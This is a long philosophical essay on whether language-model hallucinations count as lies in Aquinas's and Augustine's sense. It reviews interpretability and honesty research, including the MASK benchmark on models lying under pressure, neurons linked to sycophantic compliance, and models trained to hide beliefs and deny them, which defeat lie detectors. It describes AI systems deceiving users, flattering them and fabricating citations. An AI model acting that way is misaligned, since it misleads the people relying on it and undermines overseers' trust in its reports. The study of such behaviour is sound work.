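Suppose a parrot has learned the words "The train leaves at 9:10" from a former owner who worked at a station. A visitor will hear a false sentence, since the train leaves at 9:40. But the parrot would make the same sounds in a town without a railway, so it seems only to have made a noise like a sentence. According to Roy and Oliveira e Silva, the Augustine scholar Peter King says that, on Augustine's view, someone who merely obeys a rule is like a parrot. Unlike the parrot, a language model composes new sentences that fit the question it is asked.

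Suppose a printer's error changes a train's departure time on a timetable from 9:40 to 9:10. Both the railway company and the printer meant 9:40, so no one's reason joined the sign "9:10" to this train. Passengers would still call the timetable wrong, and the company would have to correct it. A sentence can therefore be false even though nobody chose or considered what it signifies. But the example doesn't show that a sentence can be false when no reason is involved at all, because the company was trying to state a departure time.

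A clock that stopped at 9:10 also misinforms anyone who looks at it at 9:40. It is false in both of the senses in question 17, since it falls short of the clockmaker's art and gives rise to a false opinion. The first defect remains at 9:10 the next morning, when the clock shows the right time. It seems wrong to add that the clock has made a false statement, because its hands don't affirm one thing of another, as a sentence does. For Aquinas, truth and falsity in speech belong to sentences and not to single terms.

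A model's wrong answer is most like the misprint, because the error is in a sentence of a public language. The comparison is imperfect, since a misprint corrupts a statement that somebody was trying to make, and a model's answer may not come from an attempt to state anything.

### Whether words keep their meaning without a speaker's intention

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) is the fullest recent defence of the view that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false. It begins with three claims that can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, an utterance is meaningful only if the speaker has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Many philosophers of language accept the second claim. They think, for example, that a speaker's intention settles whether "racket" on a given occasion is the word for a noise or for sports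 equipment.

Emily Bender and her colleagues, in the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", reject the first claim and treat the meaning readers find in the output as an illusion. Stone and Stojnić think this view makes ordinary criticism of chatbots hard to explain. They describe an exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays for a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved the text, but it generated the sentence "I am actually reading them—every word", along with quotations that were not in her work. The output had to mean something that could be checked against her essays for Guinzburg to be able to object that the quotations were fabricated.

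Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim instead, for people as well as machines. Their evidence includes slips of the tongue. In the psychological models they use, a speaker who wants to express a concept activates the word for it in a mental network, and activation spreads to related words. Occasionally the speaker says a related word by mistake, as in "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may similarly say "rats". The result is a false sentence about rats, which would be marked wrong in a quiz even though the speaker never intended to use that word.

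In another of their examples, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly say she followed instructions. She was wrong about what the doctor meant, but it would be bizarre to tell her the message had no meaning.

Without intentions, something else has to distinguish words from accidental marks, such as the shape of "Spain" that a wave leaves in the sand. For Stone and Stojnić, the difference is how the mark was produced. A speaker produces a word by selecting an item acquired from a chain of uses that goes back to the word's coining. They argue that language models do something similar. Training adjusts a model's internal representations so that "racket" near "tennis" and "racket" near "din" lead to different predictions, and these representations then help determine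 which words the model generates. A parrot that repeats a fixed string of sounds would probably fail this test.

Stone and Stojnić extend the argument to words such as "he" and "there", whose reference changes with the occasion. Many philosophers think the speaker's intention fixes the reference. But people who read "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" tend to take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make better sense. They infer that a rule of the language makes the pronoun refer to the person named in the parallel position. If such rules settle reference in general, a chatbot's sentence can have a definite content even if no one intended it.

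A critic can reply that everyone who makes a slip already understands the language, so slips depend on a practice among people who usually mean what they say. Stone and Stojnić can accept this, because a model's words come from the same practice. They compare a model to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. This answers the first premise of the argument against material falsity, provided that a sentence can be materially false, and not only an act of stating. But they deliberately leave open whether a chatbot itself asserts anything.

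### Who makes the statement

The company that deploys a model might be the one making the statement, as a railway does through an automatic station sign. The sign's designers decided how the railway's data should turn into words, so when the sign shows a delay, the railway is informing passengers of it. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) consider similar cases in which AI systems generate proxy assertions on behalf of human beings.

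Stone and Stojnić point out, however, that a chatbot generally has no set of data to put into words, and that no designer decides what a particular sentence should convey. The developers of a model that outputs "Chicago" may never have thought about Obama's birthplace. They may be responsible for the error, as a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite, but it doesn't follow that they have stated anything. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a different objection to the proxy view, that people can make sense of their exchanges with chatbots only by attributing the utterances to the chatbots themselves. That leaves a choice between broadening the notion of responsibility and denying that these utterances are real speech.

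The reader of a chatbot's output supplies an understanding of the words, but understanding a sentence is not the same as stating it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains chatbot conversation in terms of make-believe. On a view of this kind, someone who asks about Obama and reads "Chicago" goes along with the idea that somebody has told her so. She can do this without stating the answer herself or even believing it.

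The remaining possibility is that the model makes the statement. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) defines the "Thesis of Chatbot Assertion" as the claim that chatbots can assert things and that some of their present output is assertion. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes a good argument for it from Freiman and Miller. When an employee makes an announcement over an airport loudspeaker, it is an assertion. If a computer makes the same announcement, it has the same function, and passengers learn from it in the same way. A defender of machine assertion can even concede that the ordinary concept of assertion involves belief and decision. If these make no difference to how listeners gain knowledge, a "quasi-assertion" without them may be just as good.

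The example is of limited help with chatbots. An airport computer usually relays information that the airport has chosen to announce, so it is easy to regard the airport as the speaker. A model's answer about Obama's birthplace has no such speaker behind it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the bolder claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that can believe, know and assert. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system.

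Butlin and Viebahn argue that present models don't assert. In their view, anything that asserts must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They base the second requirement on the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A colleague who keeps giving people the wrong train times can expect complaints and a loss of trust. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that a model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness, or for fidelity to sources, may let a model meet the first requirement, but the model will still fail the second.

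Almotahari reaches the same conclusion through an ethical argument. When one person successfully tells another something, the speaker considers what the hearer wants to know and tries to get it right for her, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. Someone who benefits from a partner's respect in a shared undertaking and doesn't return it is free riding, so if models had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them respect too. Almotahari maintains that people owe present-day models no such respect, and concludes that the models lack discursive respect, can't be cooperative speakers, and can't pass on knowledge the way people do when they assert something. People may still learn from models as they learn from a reliable clock, by reading off information that nobody has told them.

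This argument depends on a moral judgement about what people owe models, and a reader who is unsure of that judgement should be equally unsure of the conclusion. Butlin and Viebahn's argument avoids that difficulty but makes assertion depend partly on how others can treat the speaker, whereas Aquinas considers only the speaker's own act. A model could meet both of their requirements and still make no statement in Aquinas's sense if it didn't intend to make anything known. The loudspeaker argument isn't meant to show such an intention, and Cappelen and Dever's claim needs the explanation that Stone and Stojnić ask for. The case that models make statements in Aquinas's sense is therefore weak so far.

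*Chatting with Bots* proposes a middle position in which chatbots are "proto-assertors". Aquinas describes a comparable category, animals that make things known without intending to. But unlike a monkey's alarm call, a model's output is often a complete sentence that affirms or denies something of a subject, so it has the form needed to be true or false.

### False content or a conflict with the mind

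Can words be materially false when nobody has made a statement with them? For Brower, the matter of an assertion is its content, so an assertion is materially false if the proposition it expresses is false. On Austriaco's reading, material falsity is a mismatch between words and mind, so a model without a mind could never produce it, however wrong its answers were.

Honest mistakes count against Austriaco's reading, and so does Ibbieta's accidental truth.

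| Speaker | Is there material falsity, on Brower's reading? | On Austriaco's reading? | Aquinas's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller who misreads the timetable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ibbieta, who accidentally tells the truth | No | Yes | No, because what he says is true |

Austriaco's own example raises the same problem for his reading. A man tells a colleague that it is sunny, because it was sunny when he was outside, but it has since begun to drizzle. Austriaco says the man utters a falsehood without realising it. Since the man says exactly what he thinks, the falsehood can only be a mismatch between his words and the weather.

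Austriaco's reading may come from article 3, where Aquinas says that lying is bad in kind because it is an act with inappropriate matter. Aquinas explains that it is wrong to signify in words what one doesn't have in mind. "Matter" there means what the act is concerned with, and it is inappropriate because it conflicts with the mind. In article 1, by contrast, material falsity is the falsity of what is said.

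Brower's reading is right, but it doesn't settle whether a language model's false output is a false statement. He defines material falsity as a property of assertions, which he says require an intention to express a proposition. If a model has no such intention, its output can have false content but isn't a false assertion.

Austriaco's discussion of greetings in his article suggests how to describe this. He treats the spoken words as matter, to which speakers can give the form of a question or a greeting. A model's output may be similar matter, a meaningful sentence that a person can use to make a statement. If the sentence's content is false, it already has what would make that statement materially false. So the objector may well be right that a model makes no statements in Aquinas's sense, but its sentences can still be materially false.

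### Material falsity in the four cases

In Case A, the sentence "Obama was born in Chicago" is false in content, whatever happens inside the model. Case B is less simple because the name has to refer to somebody. If a user asks about a particular Brenda Johnston who was born elsewhere, the answer "Portland" is materially false. If nobody has a particular woman in mind, it is unclear who the sentence is about, so it may not be false. Many women must have that name, and one of them may well have been born in Portland.

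Case C involves expressions that are not sentences. A dissertation title is neither true nor false by itself, just as single terms are neither for Aquinas. But ChatGPT gave the title in response to a question about Adam Kalai's dissertation, so its output amounted to the false sentence that his dissertation had this title. Similarly, a fabricated legal citation in a brief conveys that a court decided such a case. When a lawyer signs the brief, a human makes that statement, and it is materially false whether or not machines can make assertions.

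Case D has no material falsity, because a sentence that gives the correct birthday is true even though the model had learned nothing about the person. The same goes for the summary that gave the correct sales figure when the memo had misprinted it, although that output counts as a hallucination. A lucky guess can still show that a model is badly made. If its developers wanted it to give a birthday only when it had learned the date, the correct answer is a failure of their art, like the right time on the stopped clock.

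## Formal falsity: whether a hallucinating model wills to say what is false

"Obama was born in Chicago" is materially false whether a person or a model produces it. For Aquinas, it is a lie only if it also has formal falsity, the will to say something false. If models make no statements, they can't will to make false ones. But the main reason to doubt that they make statements was that nobody had shown an intention behind their words, so evidence of an intention would bear on whether they make statements as well as whether they will to make false ones.

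### A belief and a will to contradict it

Formal falsity requires that the speaker believes something and wills to say the contrary. Sartre's prisoner Ibbieta meets both conditions. He thinks Gris is hiding with his cousins, and he chooses to say that Gris is in the cemetery. If he had no idea where Gris was, his answer would not conflict with anything he believed. If he believed Gris was with his cousins but muttered "the cemetery" in a fever, his words would conflict with his belief, but he would not have chosen to say anything false.

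Brower's definition mentions only belief, which is usually enough for a human speaker. With a machine, looking for belief and will separately is safer, because a model might contain information that conflicts with its output even though nothing in the model aimed at the conflict.

### Why a Thomist would deny both

For Aquinas, the will is an appetite that follows reason. It inclines a person towards what the intellect presents as good, so a being without an intellect has no will. Such a being also can't regard a sentence as false, since that requires a judgement of the intellect.

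Aquinas considers an apparent counterexample when he discusses choice, in the first half of the second part of the *Summa*. A hound chasing a stag reaches a place where three roads meet. It finds no scent on two of them and takes the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that the hound neither reasons nor chooses. An arrow flies straight to the target because an archer aimed it, and a clock moves in an orderly way because of its maker's skill. Similarly, the hound's cleverness comes from God, who gave it its nature. A Thomist can extend this reply to language models, whose sentences look reasoned because people wrote the training text and engineers fitted the model to it.

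A critic may answer that a clockmaker plans how the hands will move, whereas no developer planned the output "Chicago". This difference makes a model an unusual artefact, but it doesn't show that the model understands anything. The Thomist can also make a more basic argument from Aquinas's view that the intellect grasps natures in general, such as what a city is, and that no bodily organ can do this. That view gives good reason to deny that a computer has an intellect, but anyone who rejects it needs another reason to think a model is more like the hound than the hunter.

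It is hard to name an experiment that would change a Thomist's mind, because the hound already shows that behaviour can look reasoned when it isn't. Aquinas's argument that human beings understand rests partly on each person's experience of understanding. A model can generate a description of such an experience, but it learned to do so from people's descriptions, so its words are poor evidence that it has had one.

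### What could count as a belief or a will in a machine

On a functional view, a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *The MASK Benchmark* to test whether models lie. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, they argue, it will name Paris when asked for the capital, and it will give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the capital from the south of France. They grant that people still dispute whether models believe things as humans do. In their test, a model's belief is the answer it gives when it is not pressured to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently.

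A functionalist can treat the will in a similar way, by defining an aim as a state that selects outputs for what they will achieve. If a model describes a product accurately to most people but falsely to customers whom the truth would put off, this selectiveness is evidence that it aims at sales and uses falsehood as a means. A functionalist would therefore accept experiments as evidence of formal falsity if they showed that the model answers correctly under neutral conditions, uses the same information elsewhere, and contradicts that information when a falsehood serves some purpose.

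By this standard, a false answer to a plain question rarely conflicts with a belief. Suppose a model always answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born, and also sends a tourist looking for his birthplace to Chicago. It counts as believing that he was born there, and Ren and colleagues would call its error inaccuracy. If a model's answers change from one trial to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, it counts as having no belief on the matter.

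This conclusion follows partly from defining a model's beliefs by its answers. A critic could suspect that the model holds the correct answer without revealing it in its replies. Researchers have to look at what happens inside the model to test this.

### Wrong answers that resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 prompts to LLaMA-3-8B, which answered 3,506 correctly. To identify errors that depended on the name in the prompt, they cut the path from the name to the answer. If this shifted the model's probabilities by more than the average shift for correct answers, they classed the error as Case A. They classed the other errors as Case B.

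They then compared the model's internal processes. In Case A, information about the person passed through the layers in much the same way as when the model answered correctly. In Case B, much less of it reached the point where the model produces its answer. The model also concentrated its probability on a few candidates for correct answers and Case A errors, but spread it over many for Case B errors.

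Cheang and colleagues next tested whether a detector could tell wrong answers from correct ones. Some detectors were probes, small classifiers that they trained on the model's internal activity. Others used a single number, such as the probability of the answer or how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be an error than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

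They also tried to train LLaMA to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong. They paired 1,000 errors of one kind with refusals, kept 1,000 correct answers unchanged, and tested the result on new questions.

| | Case A errors | Case B errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection in LLaMA (AUROC) | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Detection in Mistral-7B (AUROC) | 0.46–0.63 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Refusals by LLaMA after training on that kind of error | 33% | 82% |

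The model trained to refuse on Case B errors also refused 28 per cent of Case A questions and 29.5 per cent of questions it had previously answered correctly. The training therefore did not separate Case A errors from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true.

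If a learned association is the nearest thing the model has to a belief, a Case A error agrees with that belief, so "Chicago" is false but not contra mentem. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Some probes scored above chance, at up to 0.69, and a better probe might find a difference that these missed. The study also covers only short factual completions by two fairly small models.

In Case B, the model seems to hold no belief that its answer could contradict. The high detection scores show that its internal activity carries a sign that it isn't recalling anything. Even if this sign amounted to the model knowing that it doesn't know the answer, it would not be a belief that Brenda Johnston was born somewhere other than Portland. A person who answered in that state would be treating the unknown as known, which Augustine distinguishes from lying.

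### Correct answers that the model does not select

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, describe errors that look more like lies. They asked each of eight models, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 factual questions. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they checked whether they could read the correct one from its middle layers.

The researchers used three reading methods. The first applies the model's final step to an earlier layer, as though the model had to answer at that point. The second corrects for earlier layers encoding information somewhat differently. The third is a trained probe. They counted the correct answer as readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

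The correct answer was readable in about 23 to 43 per cent of failures, depending on the model and the method. Some of this is an artefact, because a probe trained on random labels also flagged 10 to 15 per cent of failures. All three methods agreed on 10 to 16 per cent of failures. So a correct answer is sometimes present in a readable form when the model outputs a wrong one.

To explain why the correct answer loses, Ruscio and Thompson use what they call the selection margin. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a score, called a logit. The selection margin is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of its strongest rival, so a negative margin means that the rival wins. Each logit also divides into a baseline, which comes from the model's average state across many questions, and a part due to the particular prompt. Invented numbers for the question about Obama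 show how this works:

| | Honolulu | Chicago | Honolulu minus Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Effect of this prompt | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Total logit | 14 | 16 | −2 |

In this example, the prompt favours Honolulu, but not by enough to overcome Chicago's higher baseline score. A margin of −2 makes Chicago about seven times as probable as Honolulu, since the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits. In the real models, the baseline favoured the wrong answer in 67 to 82 per cent of failures, and baseline scores tended to be higher for common tokens. But word frequency isn't the whole explanation, because when the researchers removed the part of the final state associated with it, the correct token won in only 2 to 5 per cent of failures.

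Raising the support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's correct answers worked much better. The model then produced the correct token in 83 to 92 per cent of failures. The complete answer was right in only 31 to 38 per cent, because the model often started with the right token and continued wrongly. The edit was no more successful on failures where the correct answer had been readable, so a readable answer is not one that the model was just about to give.

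Ruscio and Thompson claim only that a named method can decode the answer from the model. They decline to call this hidden knowledge, and write that their measure "should not be interpreted as a belief state". Their three methods often give different results about which answers are readable, and later layers may change or suppress what an earlier layer contains.

Aquinas's remarks about the eye suggest the same caution. A readable "Honolulu" in a middle layer may be like an accurate image in the eye, which involves no judgement that the image is accurate. A functionalist would instead require the model to use the information as a belief, by relying on it in other answers and in its actions.

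### A choice or a slip of the tongue

Someone could still argue that these models lie, because they had both the correct answer and the wrong one available and selected the wrong one. If a witness had the right name in mind and gave another, a jury might well infer that he had lied.

The jury would be assuming that the witness gave the wrong name because it was wrong. Ibbieta rejects "with his cousins" because he thinks it is true, so his belief about where Gris is hiding makes him less likely to name that place. If a model's readable answer worked like Ibbieta's belief, it would make the model less likely to give the correct answer.

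Ruscio and Thompson found evidence to the contrary. When they removed the trace of the correct answer from the layer where they could read it best, the correct token's margin over the competing token fell by a further 1.4 to 3.5 logits. Removing a random component of the same size changed the margin by less than 0.1 logits. They treat this result as provisional because some of the older records need checking. If it holds, the trace made the correct answer more likely, but the model still gave the wrong one.

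In a second experiment, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 questions per model that the model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, for example with "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". Partway through the computation, they copied the internal state from the successful version into the failing one. This recovered the correct token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 per cent when they copied a state from a different question. The model could evidently produce the correct answer, but a change of label is not a reason to say something false.

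These errors resemble slips of the tongue, such as "tennis bat" for "tennis racket", in which a speaker who means to say something true says a related word by mistake. In Aquinas's terms, a slip is false per accidens, so it has material falsity without formal falsity, even though the speaker knows the truth as he speaks.

The comparison has limits. A person who says "bat" instead of "racket" usually accepts the correction at once, but in the experiments, even forcing the right first token left most answers wrong. Saying "bat" is also a slip because the speaker intended to say "racket", and nobody has shown that a model intends to give the correct answer and misses. Calling its error a slip can therefore assume that the model has a mind, which is in dispute.

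A Thomist would do better to compare the error to a misprint, which no speaker chooses. A functionalist who thinks models have beliefs can still compare it to a slip. On either description, the model does not will to say anything false.

A man who can't quite recall a name, and gives another that he recognises is wrong to end an awkward silence, has lied on Aquinas's definition, even though he couldn't have told the truth. To make a similar charge against a model, a researcher would have to show that it had marked "Chicago" as wrong before producing it. Being able to read "Honolulu" in the model doesn't show this, since a model may encode support for both cities, just as a person may half remember two names.

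### Whether a model errs in order to please

People seldom say false things for the sake of falsehood. They usually want money, safety or approval, and choose the false statement as a means to get it. If models have a comparable aim that makes them put giving an answer ahead of telling the truth, a hallucination might be a willed falsehood too.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, offer some evidence of this kind. They took trivia questions, sampled ten answers to each, and kept 1,000 that a model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They trained a classifier to predict errors from the activity of as few neurons as possible. A neuron in a language model is a small unit whose activity contributes to the output of a layer. In six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the classifier used fewer than one neuron in a thousand. It classified 70 to 84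 per cent of answers correctly on new trivia questions, against 56 to 68 per cent for the same number of neurons chosen at random.

To find out what these neurons do, the researchers weakened or strengthened their activity. Strengthening them generally made models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, followed misleading information, gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and obeyed harmful instructions. In some tests, though, compliance fell at certain strengths. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode a general tendency to satisfy the user, even when that means saying something false. They compare this tendency to the way people lie to be socially acceptable.

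That comparison goes beyond the evidence. A guest who praises a bad dinner believes it was bad. The errors used to train the classifier came from questions the model got wrong ten times out of ten, so by the test of consistency the model believed its wrong answers. The neurons may well make the model more likely to answer when it should decline. This would explain why it answers at all, but not why it would give an answer it believes is false.

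Gao and colleagues also applied their classifiers to the base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and the classifiers still predicted errors better than chance. Instruction tuning had changed these neurons relatively little. Whatever these neurons do, the tendency begins before developers train a model to please its users.

The classifiers' success in predicting errors can be reconciled with Cheang and colleagues' finding that internal states don't reveal truth if the classifiers mostly detect Case B errors, in which the model isn't recalling anything. Gao and colleagues don't separate the two cases, so their work doesn't show whether this is so. A classifier's ability to detect a false answer also doesn't show that the model regards the answer as false. Similarly, a doctor may see from a scan that a patient's memory is failing while the patient sincerely believes what he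 misremembers.

A dinner guest would be a closer comparison for a model that abandons a correct answer when a user doubts it, because the model has at least given the correct answer earlier. But a person who changes his answer under questioning may have changed his mind, so an experiment on lying has to apply pressure without giving a reason to believe something else.

These studies look inside models much smaller than the most capable ones now in use. More capable models recall more facts but still hallucinate. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall but only fifteenth in a measure of how often models refuse or say they don't know instead of giving a wrong answer.

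### Falsehoods on instruction

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, study false answers to questions that a model can answer correctly. When they ask Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of Australia, it normally answers Canberra, but it names another city when told to lie.

The researchers traced how the model forms the false answer. A chat model's input contains markers between the user's question and the reply. At these markers, the middle layers already favoured wrong cities such as Sydney and Melbourne. The markers drew information from the word "Australia" at around the tenth layer and from the word "lie" slightly later. When the researchers blocked either connection, the model became worse at lying. They did not find that the model used the markers in the same way when it answered truthfully.

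They then switched off parts of the model called attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. With 12 of its 1,024 heads switched off, the model instructed to lie gave false answers only about as often as it hallucinates without that instruction. In one example, the unaltered model was asked for made-up answers and described Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans. Given the same request with 20 heads switched off, it correctly identified him as the founder of Amazon.

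These edits contained no information about Bezos or Australia, so the model itself supplied the correct answer once the edits disabled the components producing a false one. Ruscio and Thompson, by contrast, had to add support for the correct answer to get the first token right. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the model answered falsely because it was instructed to, but no comparable instruction explains "Chicago" in Case A.

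This alone doesn't make the instructed answer a lie. If a teacher says "Tell me a lie about Australia" and a pupil replies that its capital is Sydney, most people would call the reply part of a game. The pupil chooses a false sentence but doesn't present it as true. A better experiment gives the model a reason to present a falsehood as true.

### Falsehoods under pressure

The MASK benchmark does this on a large scale. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a situation in which a false answer would serve some goal. In some examples, the model is privately given a fact and encouraged to tell the user something different. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, because these might change the model's belief.

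They also asked each model about the same proposition three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie only if it contradicted the model's consistent answer without pressure. A second language model classified the replies, and the resulting verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150.

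In the 2025 paper, lie rates ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (a correlation of −0.60). If lies under pressure were just ignorance, they should have been rarer in the more accurate models.

Ren and colleagues define lying as saying what one doesn't believe with the intention that someone else should believe it. But their procedure doesn't check for that intention, which they say is built into the examples. They measure whether a model's statement conflicts with its belief, so their results bear more directly on Aquinas's contra mentem than on their own definition.

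Scores have risen since then. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *MASK*, reports the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie. In October 2026 the scores ranged from about 42 to 96 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 per cent when it reasoned before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 95.4 per cent for that model and 90.3 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These scores count evasive replies and missing beliefs as honest, and Scale Labs reports that together they make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses. A model can therefore raise its score by declining to answer, without telling the truth more often.

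The conflict between a model's answers still has to be explained by something like a will, and pressure on the model provides such an explanation. If a model answers correctly in a neutral setting but falsely when the falsehood would help its employer, the change serves a goal, whereas an error caused by putting a new label before the question serves none. The MASK cases are therefore closer to formal falsity than any of the hallucinations, including those in which the correct answer is readable.

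A model prompted to play a dishonest press officer may not will to say what is false, since it could be continuing a story, as an actor continues a scene. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, raise a related problem about models trained to say false things. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have acquired what they call a conditioned reflex. They studied seven families of models that other researchers had built to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that these models held beliefs contrary to their statements.

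Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models whose beliefs they could check more directly, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. One has a hidden belief that its user is female. Asked to translate the user's sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine form *allée*. Asked whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then denies it in its answer. The model relies on the information in one task and contradicts it in another, as a functionalist would require.

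Another of these models fabricates academic citations on AI safety. Its output could match a Case C hallucination word for word, so someone who read only the invented citation could not tell which process had produced it. The trained model describes the hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it when asked. When ChatGPT invented a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, however, nothing showed that it had marked the title as false.

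Lie detectors don't reliably show whether a model is lying either. Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on 31 models that were prompted to lie and had 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Detection generally improved as the models became more capable. On models trained to lie, the three detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The fourth detector, which read the written reasoning, reached 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. A detector's failure to flag a hallucination as a lie is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't lie. The case against formal falsity in hallucinations rests more on the lack of any positive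 sign that the model holds a contrary belief and wills to contradict it.

A Thomist can accept all these results and still deny that any model has lied. Aquinas treats the limbs as instruments of the will, and a model could be an instrument too. When a researcher types "Tell a lie", the researcher wills the falsehood. This explanation works less well for Huan and colleagues' example of a model whose operator tells it to sell a product at any cost. The model might invent a virtue that the product lacks, but the operator wanted sales and may never have wanted that false sentence. A functionalist can attribute the choice of sentence to the model. The Thomist has to say that nobody willed it, although it is false, contradicts what the model outputs elsewhere, and helps to make the sale.

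## Honest error and rashness

A hallucination without formal falsity isn't a lie, but there is more than one way to say something false without lying. The traveller who misread the timetable made an honest error. The timetable that gave 9:10 for 9:40 contained a misprint. Someone who says the train leaves at 9:10 because he vaguely assumes that trains leave at about that time commits what Augustine calls rashness (*temeritas*). All these statements are materially false, and none has formal or effective falsity, so Aquinas's three falsities don't distinguish them.

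### What makes an error honest

In an honest error, the speaker believes what he says and means to tell the truth. Aquinas considers people who swear to a falsehood in good faith in *Of Perjury*, question 98 of the same part of the *Summa*. When someone takes the false to be true, he writes, what they say is materially false but "formally true, as related to the will". The traveller was trying to tell the stranger the truth, whereas nobody put forward the misprinted 9:10 as either true or false.

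For a Thomist who denies that models have an intellect or a will, a hallucination is like a misprint in that it has neither formal falsity nor formal truth. A functionalist has to check whether the model believed what it said and aimed to say what is true, since honest error requires both.

By the functional test, a consistent Case A answer counts as a belief, but the aim is harder to identify. Pretraining fits a model to its text, including the mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues note that base models can reproduce them. Post-training may reward correct answers, but the reward depends on a grader. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. Training with such a grader fits a model to produce answers the grader accepts,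 which are usually but not always right.

An honest person also withdraws a statement when shown good evidence against it, but not when someone merely expresses doubt. Some models that Gao and colleagues studied gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt, which counts against their having a firm aim at truth. A functionalist could still call a Case A error honest if the developers had trained the model for accuracy and it responded to evidence as an honest person does. In Case B, the model has no belief about where Brenda Johnston was born, so "Portland" can't be an honest error. A person who gave that answer with as little information, and thought he knew it, would be rash.

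### Augustine on treating the unknown as known

In *On Lying*, Augustine distinguishes believing from opining. Someone who believes something may be aware that he doesn't know it, while someone who opines thinks he knows what he does not. Neither lies if he says what he thinks. But Augustine adds that either may still be at fault if he believes what he ought not to or takes something unknown for something known, "even though it should be true".

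Rashness, like lying, therefore doesn't depend on whether the words are false. A rash speaker says what he believes, unlike a liar, but he is more certain than his evidence justifies. A guide who heard a cathedral's date once from a stranger and repeats it to tourists as something he knows is just as rash if the date is right. Case D has the same structure, since the model outputs a correct birthday without having learned it.

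After the example of the robbers, Augustine returns to people who mistake the false for the true, or the unknown for the known. He says they may be guilty of rashness. But if they want others to believe only what they themselves say and hold, they are not lying under any of his four definitions, so he doesn't need to decide which one is correct.

Augustine is more lenient in a later book, *The Enchiridion*. He writes that a man who says something false in good faith can sometimes be charged with rashness, if he accepted the falsehood "through carelessness". The earlier book could be taken to blame anyone who is wrongly sure of something, but this one leaves room for an error that is honest and careful. The traveller's error would be of this kind if the timetable were badly printed and he had read it twice.

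In the same chapter, Augustine calls the man who is honestly wrong better than the man who means to deceive and accidentally tells the truth. But he also holds that an honest error can be worse than a lie. He thinks it is far better to lie that a dead man is alive than to believe sincerely that Christ will one day die again. The general point doesn't depend on his theology, since a nurse who honestly misreads a dose can do much more harm than a guest who lies about liking the soup.

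### Aquinas's rule for witnesses

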